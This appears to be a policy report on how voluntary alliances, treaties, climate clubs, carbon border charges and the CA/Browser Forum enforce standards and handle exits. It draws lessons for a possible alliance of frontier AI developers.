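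The concession drove out one member and failed to keep others. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in ethical lending, left in protest at the weaker rules, according to BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Banking Alliance votes 'overwhelmingly' to loosen requirements*. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. On 27 August the steering group paused the alliance's activities and asked members to vote on replacing membership with a set of guidelines (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025. Its guidance on setting targets is still available to any bank, with all references to the alliance removed.

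It is hard to say what the alliance achieved. TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) describes a London School of Economics study of banks' climate policies. None of the banks assessed had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and 61 per cent had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. The study doesn't show what these banks would have done without the alliance, but it suggests that the alliance's promises had a limited effect on their policies.

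### Antitrust law and alliances of AI companies

Jessop (2025), reporting for Reuters, links the departures to allegations by some American lawmakers that membership broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade. A bank may decide alone to stop lending to coal companies, but if forty banks agree to do it together, the companies may have nowhere else to borrow, and a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The alliance argued that each bank set its own targets and chose its own clients. No court had ruled on the question when the alliance closed, but membership was already expensive for the six American banks, from which Republican attorneys general had been demanding documents since 2022.

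Texas added a commercial penalty. It bars large public contracts with companies that boycott the oil and gas industry, and its attorney general had placed several banks under review because they belonged to the alliance. He ended reviews in January 2025 after the banks left. The only material penalty was therefore for membership, and banks that left faced little more than criticism. Similar pressure affected other parts of finance. An alliance of insurers closed in 2024, and the asset managers' group suspended its activities in January 2025 after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, quit.

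An alliance of AI companies would face the same legal question, and the answer would depend on what they agreed to do. An agreement to run certain tests before release, or to warn each other about security flaws, restricts competition very little and benefits customers. An agreement to delay releases, limit training or refuse certain buyers reduces what the companies offer for sale, as a cartel does, whatever the motive. A baseline that requires testing carries less legal risk than a pause, though it could still cause legal trouble if the incumbents wrote tests that smaller rivals could not afford. The alliance should publish its criteria, admit any developer that meets them, and keep prices, customers and release plans out of its meetings.

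Governments can remove much of the remaining antitrust risk. A 2015 US law, for instance, exempted companies from antitrust liability for sharing information about cyber threats. Legislators could write a similar exemption for sharing test results and incident reports, or they could make the tests compulsory, so that companies comply with a law instead of an agreement among themselves. Companies would be unwise to rely on an informal assurance from one administration, since the next may treat the same meetings as a conspiracy.

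Frontier AI has far fewer leading companies than banking. A handful of developers can negotiate more easily than 150 banks, and each can see what the others release, but each departure could also do more damage. The banking alliance lasted nine months after six banks left, whereas an AI alliance that lost two leading members might have few developers left to apply its standard to, and those that stayed would be competing with faster rivals. The banks also joined mainly for their reputations, and when the politics changed, membership became a liability in the United States. Developers would have a more durable reason to stay if membership brought a financial benefit, such as eligibility for public contracts or cheaper insurance.

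### How treaties handle exit

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares how eight treaties deal with members that want to leave, counting the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol as one. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out what a member that wants to leave must do.

| Treaty | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Who has left |
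|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | None needed, but not before the end of 1936 | 2 years; the treaty then ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea in 2003, though many states don't recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States in 2002 |
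| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | None needed after 4 years | 1 year | Nobody |
| START, on nuclear arsenals (1991) | Extraordinary events | 6 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended a successor treaty |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None needed after 3 years | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events, but not during an armed conflict | 12 months | Nobody |

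(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's own text says three.)

A state that leaves under an "extraordinary events" clause decides for itself whether such events have occurred. The United States cited the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states when it left the missile treaty. North Korea blamed its withdrawal on American hostility and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, regardless of whether other governments accepted the withdrawal. No country has ever left the ozone agreements, although their exit clauses are almost the same as the one in the Paris Agreement. A state that left the Montreal Protocol would risk the trade ban, and a developing country would also lose its grants, while a state that leaves Paris loses very little. What a member loses by leaving seems to matter much more than how the exit clause is worded.

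Finke's own recommendation is stricter than a baseline standard. It would cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The proposal follows the example of the Vienna Convention, except that binding limits would apply from the start.

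A party could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If an outsider started to build one, the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead. If there were no plausible outside competitor, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

Finke only partly addresses a weakness in the five-year limit. A government that regrets joining can reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire while its companies prepare to expand, all without breaking the agreement or withdrawing from it. Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members approve the conditions, which would prevent one member from blocking them but would make it harder to persuade states outside that subset to accept the agreement.

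A rule that requires testing burdens developers less than a cap and has no obvious reason to expire, so it could run indefinitely as long as members kept revising the tests. It would still need a notice period, so that when a large member announces that it is leaving, the others have time to decide whether to carry on. Four months is probably enough, since that is a long time in frontier AI. The notice clause should also state what the departing member loses when the period ends, such as the other members' acceptance of its test results. Under the Paris Agreement a departing member loses nothing, so a government that wants to leave only has to wait out the notice period.

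## Climate clubs and the European carbon border charge

Unlike the Paris Agreement, a climate club would penalise a country for leaving, because the remaining members would put a tariff on its goods. The economist William Nordhaus designed the best-known version, which no group of countries has yet tried. The European Union has a similar charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, though its main aim is to protect European industry rather than to recruit members.

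### Nordhaus's club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from what countries do when nobody puts pressure on them. If they differ only in size, each one sets a carbon price (a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide) that reflects the damage to itself and ignores the damage to everyone else:

own carbon price = share of world output × worldwide damage per tonne

If a tonne of emissions does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output charges its polluters $2.50. Given the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average charge is about 12 per cent of the best price for the world as a whole.

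In Nordhaus's proposed climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach with a tax or tradable permits. They also charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members. Most earlier proposals used a duty on each product's carbon content. Nordhaus rejected that because most emissions come from goods that never cross a border. A carbon duty would barely affect American coal power stations, for example, since the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

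Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff on a model of the world economy with 15 regions. For each combination, a program looked for a stable membership, meaning one in which no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. Without a tariff, nobody joined at any price. With a tariff, the result depended on how much the club demanded:

| Carbon price per tonne | At a low tariff | At a higher tariff |
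|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | All or most regions join | All 15 join at 2% or more |
| $25 | 9 join at 1% | All 15 join at 2% or more |
| $50 | About 3 join at 2%, and the membership keeps changing | 13 join at 6% |
| $100 | Few join | About 4 join at 9%, and the membership keeps changing; some stay out even at 10% |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff costs an outsider no more than before. At medium tariffs, so few regions join the $100 club that it produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 club. A modest penalty can support only a modest standard, so an AI alliance has good reason to start with requirements that developers can meet cheaply.

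The model is least convincing on retaliation. With a carbon price of $25, a 4 per cent tariff and the other rich countries already in the club, joining leaves the United States $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out. Without a tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion worse off. But $36.7 billion of the benefit comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and Nordhaus assumes that they do not retaliate with tariffs. The proposal relies on changes to trade law that would permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, which large outsiders would have little reason to accept.

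Nordhaus also rules out payments between members, because members could renegotiate them endlessly. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and decide by majority, two can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and a majority can overturn any new division in the same way. The ozone fund has nevertheless lasted more than three decades, so good voting rules can probably contain the problem.

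### When joining starts to pay

The ten equal countries from the testing example can also show how a club grows or collapses. Each country now decides whether to cut emissions. As before, acting costs a country 10 and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 3, so a country that acts alone loses 7.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, asked which agreements would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider by joining. In this example, without tariffs, a group of four is self-enforcing. Each member gets a benefit of 12 for a cost of 10. If one left, the other three would each get only 9 for a cost of 10 and would stop cutting emissions, so the country that left would lose its net gain of 2. A fifth country would not gain by joining, because it gets 12 for free outside and would net only 5 inside. Barrett found that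 such agreements tend either to have few members or to require little of them. According to Nordhaus, Barrett's review of existing treaties found very few that had led countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and those few included outside penalties such as trade restrictions.

Now suppose that each member's tariff costs an outsider 1. Joining still costs a country a net 7, so a country gains by joining only if at least eight others are already members. With seven members, an outsider is indifferent. A club of five would shrink, because a member that left would save 7 and lose only 4 to tariffs. The tipping point is therefore eight members, at which the remaining countries gain by joining. If each tariff costs an outsider only 0.5, there is no tipping point. Even a full club would unravel, because a country that left would save 7 and lose only 4.5 to tariffs. All ten stay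 only if each tariff costs an outsider more than 7/9, or about 0.78.

A minimum participation threshold can get a club to its tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only after eight countries have ratified it, the eighth chooses between a club that gives it 24 at a cost of 10 and no club, so it ratifies. The ninth would net 16 outside the club (24 minus 8 in tariffs) and 17 inside, so it joins too, and the tenth gains even more by joining. The Montreal Protocol also combined a participation threshold with a trade penalty.

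Real countries are not equal, so it matters who starts. *The Club Approach* (2017) used simulations to show that fewer than five major actors can start a club that eventually cuts global emissions effectively, provided they are the right ones. Starting is even easier in Nordhaus's model, in which the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member of a club with a 2 per cent tariff. That gain again assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. If they did, the ten-country example, in which tariffs earn the members nothing, would be the better guide.

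### The G7's club has no tariff

In 2022 the G7 countries, led by Germany, agreed to set up a Climate Club, which opened in December 2023 with 36 members. Its members have no common carbon price and charge outsiders no tariff. They compare policies for heavy industry, work towards shared definitions of low-carbon steel and cement, and connect developing countries with funding and advice. In practice, the club is a technical network. It may help members that already want to cut emissions, but it gives reluctant countries no new reason to do so, and neither China nor India was among the founders.

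### How the European charge works

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) applies to steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. It is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones when they sell in the EU (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). European factories need a permit for every tonne they emit, but heavy industry has received many of its permits free so that it can compete with producers in countries with lower carbon costs. The EU created the border charge to replace those free permits (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026).

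An importer has to buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods, minus an allowance that matches the free permits European producers still get. The allowance shrinks each year and ends in 2034. The importer can also deduct any carbon price the producer has paid at home.

Suppose, using invented quantities, that making 1,000 tonnes of imported steel released 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and that the EU's benchmark for that much steel is 1,500 tonnes. In 2026 the allowance covers 97.5 per cent of the benchmark, or 1,462.5 tonnes, so the importer needs certificates for the other 537.5. The Irish EPA's *CBAM Certificates* gives the price for the first quarter of 2026 as €75.36 per tonne, which makes the bill about €40,500. In 2034, with no allowance, the bill at the same price would be €150,720. If the exporting country charged its steelmakers €20 per tonne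 of carbon dioxide, that bill would fall by €40,000, and the exporting country's government would collect the money instead of the EU. This is the main incentive the charge gives other governments to price carbon.

From October 2023, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026, but importers will start buying certificates in February 2027, according to European Commission (2026) guidance. The certificate price is the average price in the EU's emissions permit auctions, calculated quarterly for 2026 and weekly after that. In 2025 the EU exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of the covered goods a year, which removed about 90 per cent of importers from the scheme but kept about 99 per cent of the emissions covered.

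On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the carbon border charge to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). Both institutions still have to adopt the deal formally. The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026) explains that the extension should stop importers from avoiding the charge by switching from raw metal to finished or semi-finished goods. An AI rule would have a similar gap if it covered models but not the products that companies build on them. The deal also allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances. Silva (2026), in *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*, mentions an "emergency brake" for price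 spikes. Such a clause makes the charge easier to accept within the EU, but it also encourages importers to lobby for an exemption whenever the charge starts to harm their business.

### Have other countries followed?

Several countries introduced or widened carbon prices while the EU was preparing the charge. The charge's influence is clearest in Turkey, whose largest export market is the EU. Turkey passed a climate law in 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system, and its officials have named the border charge as a reason. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, but its plans to cover more industries predate the EU's proposal. India has also been building a carbon trading scheme for heavy industry, partly for domestic reasons.

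Europe's carbon border charge has probably led some countries, mostly close trading partners, to adopt carbon prices sooner, but the size of the effect is unknown. Nordhaus's analysis suggests that it will stay small, because a charge on carbon content does not affect most of a country's emissions. Exporters can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which reduces the charge they pay without reducing emissions.

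### Objections from India, Africa and the poorest countries

India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for acting unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). Under the UN climate convention, rich countries are supposed to do more than poor ones, yet the charge sets the same price for a tonne of emissions from India as for one from Germany. The dispute resurfaced at the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, where there were calls for talks on such trade measures. The EU replies that its own producers pay the same price, that it deducts carbon prices paid abroad and that the charge complies with world trade rules. Russia challenged the claim about trade rules in a case it opened at the World Trade Organization in 2025.

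Small exporters also have to pay for measuring and documenting their emissions. *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* (Das, 2026) describes added costs and weaker European demand, especially for small steel exporters. The 50-tonne exemption does little to help them because it depends on the European buyer's total imports, so a small Indian firm that supplies a large importer still has to produce the data.

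African governments worry about losing exports. In 2023 the African Climate Foundation and the London School of Economics estimated that the charge could reduce Africa's GDP by 0.9 per cent if the EU eventually applied it to all imports. That scenario goes well beyond even the extension agreed in December 2026, but a few countries depend heavily on one covered product. The least developed countries asked for an exemption or a share of the revenue. The EU gave them neither, though it has promised technical help and climate finance. EU officials argue that an exemption would encourage polluting factories to move to the exempt countries.

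The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report also describes an opportunity for countries with cheap renewable power, which could make low-carbon metals and fertilisers for the European market. But they would first have to finance new plants, and many of them lack affordable capital. The ozone treaty combined its trade ban with grants for new equipment, but the EU keeps the revenue from its carbon charge. This helps to explain why smaller states see the charge as protectionism.

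### Carbon markets as a model for frontier AI

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, World Economic Forum, 2026) proposes a market in permits for computing power. A regulator would cap the total computation available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy and trade permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with stronger safeguards would get a lower multiplier on the permits they need. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need permits for half that amount with a multiplier of 0.5 and twice that amount with a multiplier of 2. Random audits and rising penalties would deter cheating. Money from permit auctions could pay for testing capacity in countries that lack it.

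Christoph's main evidence is that emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by about 47 per cent since 2005. Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026) reports that they have now halved. But the market did not cause all of that fall. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, attributes much of the 5.5 per cent drop in German industrial emissions in 2025 to a weak economy. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the market had reduced the EU's total emissions by about 3.8 per cent between 2008 and 2016, compared with what would have happened without it. Permits were cheap at the time, but the effect was still far smaller than the 47 per cent figure might imply.

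The comparison also depends on computing power being a good unit to regulate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is, because regulators can measure computation before a model is released, outsiders can verify it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts that it is useful for deciding which models need scrutiny but calls it "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. The paper advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on computing power, as a cap on training would.

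Recent evidence has weakened the case further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* described that threshold in 2025 as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expected it to rise over time. A permit scheme that started at 10²⁶ would have missed most of those Claude models. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but would then have to regulate many more developers.

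Christoph argues that counting computation avoids subjective judgements about what models can do, but the risk multiplier depends on such judgements. In the example above, the evaluators' opinion changes the cost of a training run by a factor of four, so developers would have reason to dispute it or to train models to do well on the tests. Christoph concedes that computation is not the same as harm and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold, and presents permits as one measure among several.

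A bigger problem for a baseline standard is that a developer with weak safeguards could still train its model by buying more permits. Trading permits makes sense for carbon because it doesn't matter which factory cuts its emissions, but it makes less sense for a model that could help someone build a weapon, since careful developers elsewhere do not offset that danger. An alliance could use permits to reward safety above the minimum, but it would have to block the release of any model that fell short, however many permits its developer was willing to buy.

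Measuring computation is also harder than reading an electricity meter, because auditors would need to know what each job was for. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log every job for auditors. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

The EU's carbon market doesn't show how to bring reluctant countries in either, because it operates under one legal system. A company that hands over too few permits pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still owes the permits. An international alliance would also need a penalty for outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving only members access to the newest AI chips. Like Nordhaus's tariff, this would penalise outsiders regardless of what they sold. But unlike a tariff, which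 raises money for the countries that impose it, withholding chips would reduce their chip makers' sales, so those companies would press for exceptions. The penalty would also weaken as outsiders learned to make their own chips.

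## The CA/Browser Forum: how browser makers enforce rules for website certificates

Four software companies enforce a worldwide security standard for the web by deciding whose certificates their browsers and operating systems accept. They do this without a treaty, and unlike tariffs and carbon charges, the standard does not need governments to enforce it. The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of companies that issue certificates and companies that make browsers. Breaking these rules can put a company out of business, which is rare for a private baseline standard.

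### What a certificate proves

When people log in to their bank, the browser has to encrypt what they type and make sure that it goes to the bank. Anyone can encrypt a message with the bank's public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. An impostor could publish a different key and claim that it was the bank's, so the browser needs evidence of who owns the key. This evidence is a certificate, a small file that links a public key to a web address. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. For "extended validation" certificates, the authority also checks the organisation behind the site.

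The browser must then decide whether to trust the authority. Microsoft, Apple, Google and Mozilla (which makes Firefox) each keep a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, and build it into their software. A listed authority can vouch for others, so the browser follows the chain of signatures until it reaches an authority on the list. If it finds none, it warns the visitor that the site may be dangerous. According to *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026), about 200 major issuers depend on these four lists. An authority removed from the lists can still sign certificates, but few websites will want them.

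The system's main weakness is that a listed authority can normally issue a certificate for any web address. One careless authority therefore endangers every website, including those that have never dealt with it.

### The Forum's rules and who checks them

Netscape built the first list of trusted certificate issuers into its browser in 1995, and for ten years issuers followed no common rules. In 2005 Comodo, one of the largest issuers, called a meeting in New York. *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller) quotes a participant as saying the aim was to "come up with a plan to kill DV Certs". These were cheap certificates for which the issuer checked only that the buyer controlled the web address, and established issuers were losing business to them. The plan failed, but the group kept meeting and became the Forum. Given that history, it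 makes sense that the chair now opens face-to-face meetings with an antitrust statement that rules out discussing prices, customers or planned services.

In 2023, 55 certificate issuers and 11 browser makers could vote. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so neither group can outvote the other. Members discuss a proposal for at least a week, vote for a week and then have 30 or 60 days to raise patent claims. A rule can therefore change in about two months, fast enough even for frontier AI.

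The CA/Browser Forum's main product is the Baseline Requirements, which took effect in July 2012. They set out how an issuer must check who controls an address, what a certificate must contain and how the issuer must protect its own systems. An issuer must also cancel a faulty certificate within five days, or within 24 hours if the fault is serious. By August 2026, the Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026) had reached version 2.2.9, with another amendment under review.

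Outside auditors check issuers against criteria from either the WebTrust programme or the European standards body ETSI. One interviewee told Srivastava and colleagues that audits cost up to $150,000 a year. Audits can miss a great deal. The Dutch authority DigiNotar passed several before it collapsed in 2011.

Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency as an additional check in 2013. The issuer sends each certificate to public logs, which return a signed timestamp. Log operators can add entries but cannot delete or alter them without being detected. Google and Apple require issuers on their lists to use the logs, so a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never ordered. The logs expose unauthorised certificates only if someone checks them. In September 2025 it emerged that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an internet address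 belonging to the network company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare's alerts had missed them.

The Forum does not punish anyone. Its bylaws give it "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others", and it does not judge whether an issuer has broken a rule, according to the post *Recent incidents regarding recording Baseline Requirements version*. Issuers report their failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone can question them. Each browser maker decides what to do, and very few incidents end in the issuer's removal. Mozilla counted roughly 160 compliance incidents in a year, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-06-10 Minutes of the Forum Toronto F2F* (2025).

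### Four cases of removal

In July 2011, an Iranian hacker broke into the certificate issuer DigiNotar and used its systems to forge certificates for major websites. *WebPKI and Non-Governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Srivastava and Mueller, 2023) reports that the hacker forged more than 500 certificates and that the main targets were Gmail users in Iran. With a forged Google certificate, someone who controlled the network could pose as Gmail and read people's messages. DigiNotar knew about the break-in for weeks before the public did. After the news broke, the major browser makers stopped trusting its certificates within days of each other. The Dutch government took over its operations, and the company went bankrupt that September.

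In 2015 Google discovered that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com during a test. Google later alleged that Symantec had improperly issued more than 30,000 certificates, while Symantec admitted to 127. Symantec was the largest issuer, with over 30 per cent of valid certificates in 2015, and rejecting them all at once would have blocked a large part of the web. So Google published a plan in July 2017 to reject them in stages over successive versions of Chrome. It finished in 2018, about three years after the first discovery. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

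In March 2024, Entrust's representative, who was also the Forum's vice-chair, reported an almost trivial fault in the company's extended validation certificates, which lacked a required link to a policy document. Paul van Brouwershaven (2024), in *Entrust*, counted 24,819 of them. One Forum document required the link and another advised against it, and Entrust argued that the omission hurt nobody. It refused to cancel the certificates or, at first, to stop issuing more, because replacing them would burden thousands of customers, including banks and governments. Critics replied that another issuer had once cancelled 2.7 million in five days. Chrome's representative said that an issuer must design its systems so that customers can replace certificates promptly. According to *Where Trust Bottoms Out*, Chrome, Mozilla and Apple all removed Entrust that year, citing a pattern of failures that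 went well beyond the missing link.

On 30 May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would reject new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites repeated compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Certificates that the logs had timestamped by 31 July stayed valid until they expired. The decision did not cover Chrome on iPhones, where Apple's rules prevent Google from using its own list of trusted issuers. Chunghwa kept its seat in the CA/Browser Forum and voted on the Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) a year later.

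The sanction has become more precise since DigiNotar, because browsers can now reject only the certificates issued after a cut-off date. This spares existing customers, but it requires a date that the issuer cannot falsify. Issuers had backdated certificates several times to get around new rules, according to a proposal from the CA/Browser Forum (2019). Browsers can now use timestamps from the logs instead of the issuer's own date. Removal is therefore less disruptive, which makes the threat of it more credible.

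### How the baseline got stricter

Browser makers have long wanted certificates to expire sooner, because a stolen or mistakenly issued certificate would do damage for less time and new rules would reach the whole web faster. Issuers resisted because their customers would have to renew more often.

| In force from | Longest permitted lifetime | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 825 days | Forum vote in 2017 |
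| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple imposed it after a failed vote; Mozilla and Google followed |
| March 2026 | 200 days | Forum vote in April 2025 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | Same vote |
| March 2029 | 47 days | Same vote |

In 2019 Google asked the Forum to cut the limit on certificate lifetimes to about 13 months. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but only 35 per cent of the issuers did, so it failed. Apple then announced that its software would reject certificates valid for longer than that. Since a certificate that fails on iPhones is of little use to a website, Apple's limit became the rule for everyone.

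Six years later, Clint Wilson of Apple proposed cutting certificate lifetimes to 47 days (Wilson, 2025, *Voting Period Begins*). In the vote, 25 issuers were in favour, none were against and five abstained (CA/Browser Forum, 2025, *Ballot SC081v3*). All four browser makers that voted supported the proposal. Japan Registry Services expressed reservations about the 47-day target when it abstained, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. The Greek academic authority HARICA had argued that 100 days was short enough, but it voted yes. Some issuers had probably changed their minds, while others may have learned from 2019 that a no vote would achieve nothing.

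Automation had also made the rule easier to follow. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued free certificates automatically since 2015. Websites usually renew a certificate when two-thirds of its life has passed, which is about once a month for a 47-day certificate. Renewing that often by hand is tedious, but software can do it in a few seconds. An AI alliance could likewise demand more frequent safety tests as tests become easier to run, and could publish the schedule years in advance so that developers can prepare.

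### Why companies built the system

For their study of the Forum, published in several versions, Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller collected minutes from 369 meetings, interviewed ten active participants and sampled a million web addresses, of which 487,476 returned a certificate. Let's Encrypt had issued 61 per cent of those certificates, according to *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024). Apple, Microsoft and Google platforms accounted for about 90 per cent of browser use.

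Three interviewees thought that issuers and browser makers had an equal say, but two of the three represented browser makers. Four thought that browser makers had more power because they could remove issuers, and events after the 2019 vote support this view.

Certificates have improved. Grindal and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found errors in more than 12 per cent of certificates issued in 2012 but only 0.02 per cent of those issued in 2017. The threat of removal probably contributed, but by 2017 a few large, automated issuers with hardly any errors had also come to dominate the market, and the figures do not separate the two causes.

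In the 1990s many experts expected governments to run the certificate system. A 1995 Utah law made a state agency the top authority there, and several countries considered similar laws. Mueller argues that business moved faster. Online shops needed certificates immediately, and issuers found they could sell them under ordinary contracts. Governments had also lost trust by seeking copies of people's private keys for surveillance. In Mueller's 2025 sample, foreign issuers, mostly American, supplied most certificates even on Chinese websites.

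Grindal and colleagues add that national rules suit the web poorly because it crosses borders, and that governments are sometimes the attackers. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would have let officials read their encrypted traffic. Browser makers profit when people feel safe online. They also have no commercial reason to exclude an issuer unfairly, Grindal and colleagues argue, since they do not sell certificates. This argument is weaker for Google, whose own certificate business is among the largest issuers in the sample. Still, certificates are a tiny business compared with advertising. One estimate put the whole commercial certificate market at $160 million in 2023.

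### Criticisms

A few companies, nearly all of them American, hold power over the system. Seven of the eleven browser makers with votes in 2023 had their headquarters in the United States, and Apple and Mozilla were the only browser makers to vote in the July 2026 ballot. A browser maker can also add its own rules. Google decided that Chrome will stop accepting certificates that also identify users and devices, and this was among the most contested topics at a March 2026 meeting, according to *Key Takeaways from the CA/Browser Forum F2F in Houston, March 2026* (2026). Because the four lists are public and separate, an issuer that one company treats unfairly can still appeal to the others, but this helps little if the issuer has lost Chrome.

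Smaller states have few seats. Of the 55 issuers, 21 were European, 15 North American, 13 Asian, five Middle Eastern, one South American and none African. Anyone in smaller states can get a free certificate, but their governments have little influence over the rules.

Website owners have no vote either, although they must renew the certificates. Srivastava and colleagues describe issuers as stand-ins for website owners, and browser makers as stand-ins for the public. Outsiders can read the mailing lists and join as non-voting "interested parties".

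Critics also complain that the sanction is all or nothing. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, an opinion piece by a former engineer at a certificate authority, argues that browser makers tolerate repeated failures because removal is so drastic, and that the largest issuers may be too big to remove. It proposes smaller penalties, such as shortening the lifetimes of an offender's certificates, or barring it from issuing extended validation certificates or certificates for .com addresses. Browser makers did remove Symantec, so size does not fully protect an issuer. But a milder penalty in the first year might have corrected Symantec's behaviour without forcing thousands of websites to switch.

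The European Union has challenged the browser makers' right to decide which certificate issuers to trust. Its revised digital identity law of 2024 requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from issuers that member states have approved. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers warned that a government could approve an issuer that spied on citizens and browser makers could not remove it. Supporters replied that visitors should know who runs a website and that American companies should not have the last word on issuers under European supervision. Under the final text, which is a compromise, a browser maker may act against a certificate if it has substantiated security concerns, but it must notify the authorities. Microsoft told the Forum in June 2025 that it was preparing its Edge browser to comply. A private gatekeeper for AI should expect a similar dispute as soon as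 it rejects a model that a government has approved.

### Who could do this for language models?

People visit most websites through a browser. A browser's maker loses almost no money when it stops trusting a certificate issuer, and the affected websites can get a certificate from another issuer within minutes. No company has quite the same position with language models, though several share some of these advantages.

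Cloud providers are the closest technical equivalent to browser makers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to many developers' models, and several leading developers train on their computers. A provider could refuse to sell access to an untested model or even stop hosting its training, which would also affect models that are never released to the public. But these companies have invested in leading developers, and Google builds frontier models itself. Refusing to serve a leading developer would mean losing a very large customer or, in Google's case, blocking a competitor, which carries antitrust risk. A developer with its own data centres could ignore the providers' rules.

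App stores are easier to get around. Apple and Google could remove a chatbot from people's phones, but users could open it in a browser, and most business customers connect their software to a model directly. Chip sellers have more power over developers, but it takes effect slowly. They can refuse the next shipment, but they would lose large sales, and the refusal would not affect models that are already trained.

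Large buyers, such as government departments, banks and hospital groups, have better incentives because they want a safe product and usually have no model of their own to promote. They can write a testing requirement into their contracts and switch suppliers if a developer fails to meet it. A single buyer has little influence, so many would have to use the same clause, and even then it would not protect people who use a free chatbot at home. Governments could make the requirement a condition of sale for everyone.

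Insurers could supply the graduated penalties that the web lacks by charging developers with weak safeguards more instead of excluding them. But insurers have few past claims to base prices on, and a rich developer can go without insurance unless its customers require it.

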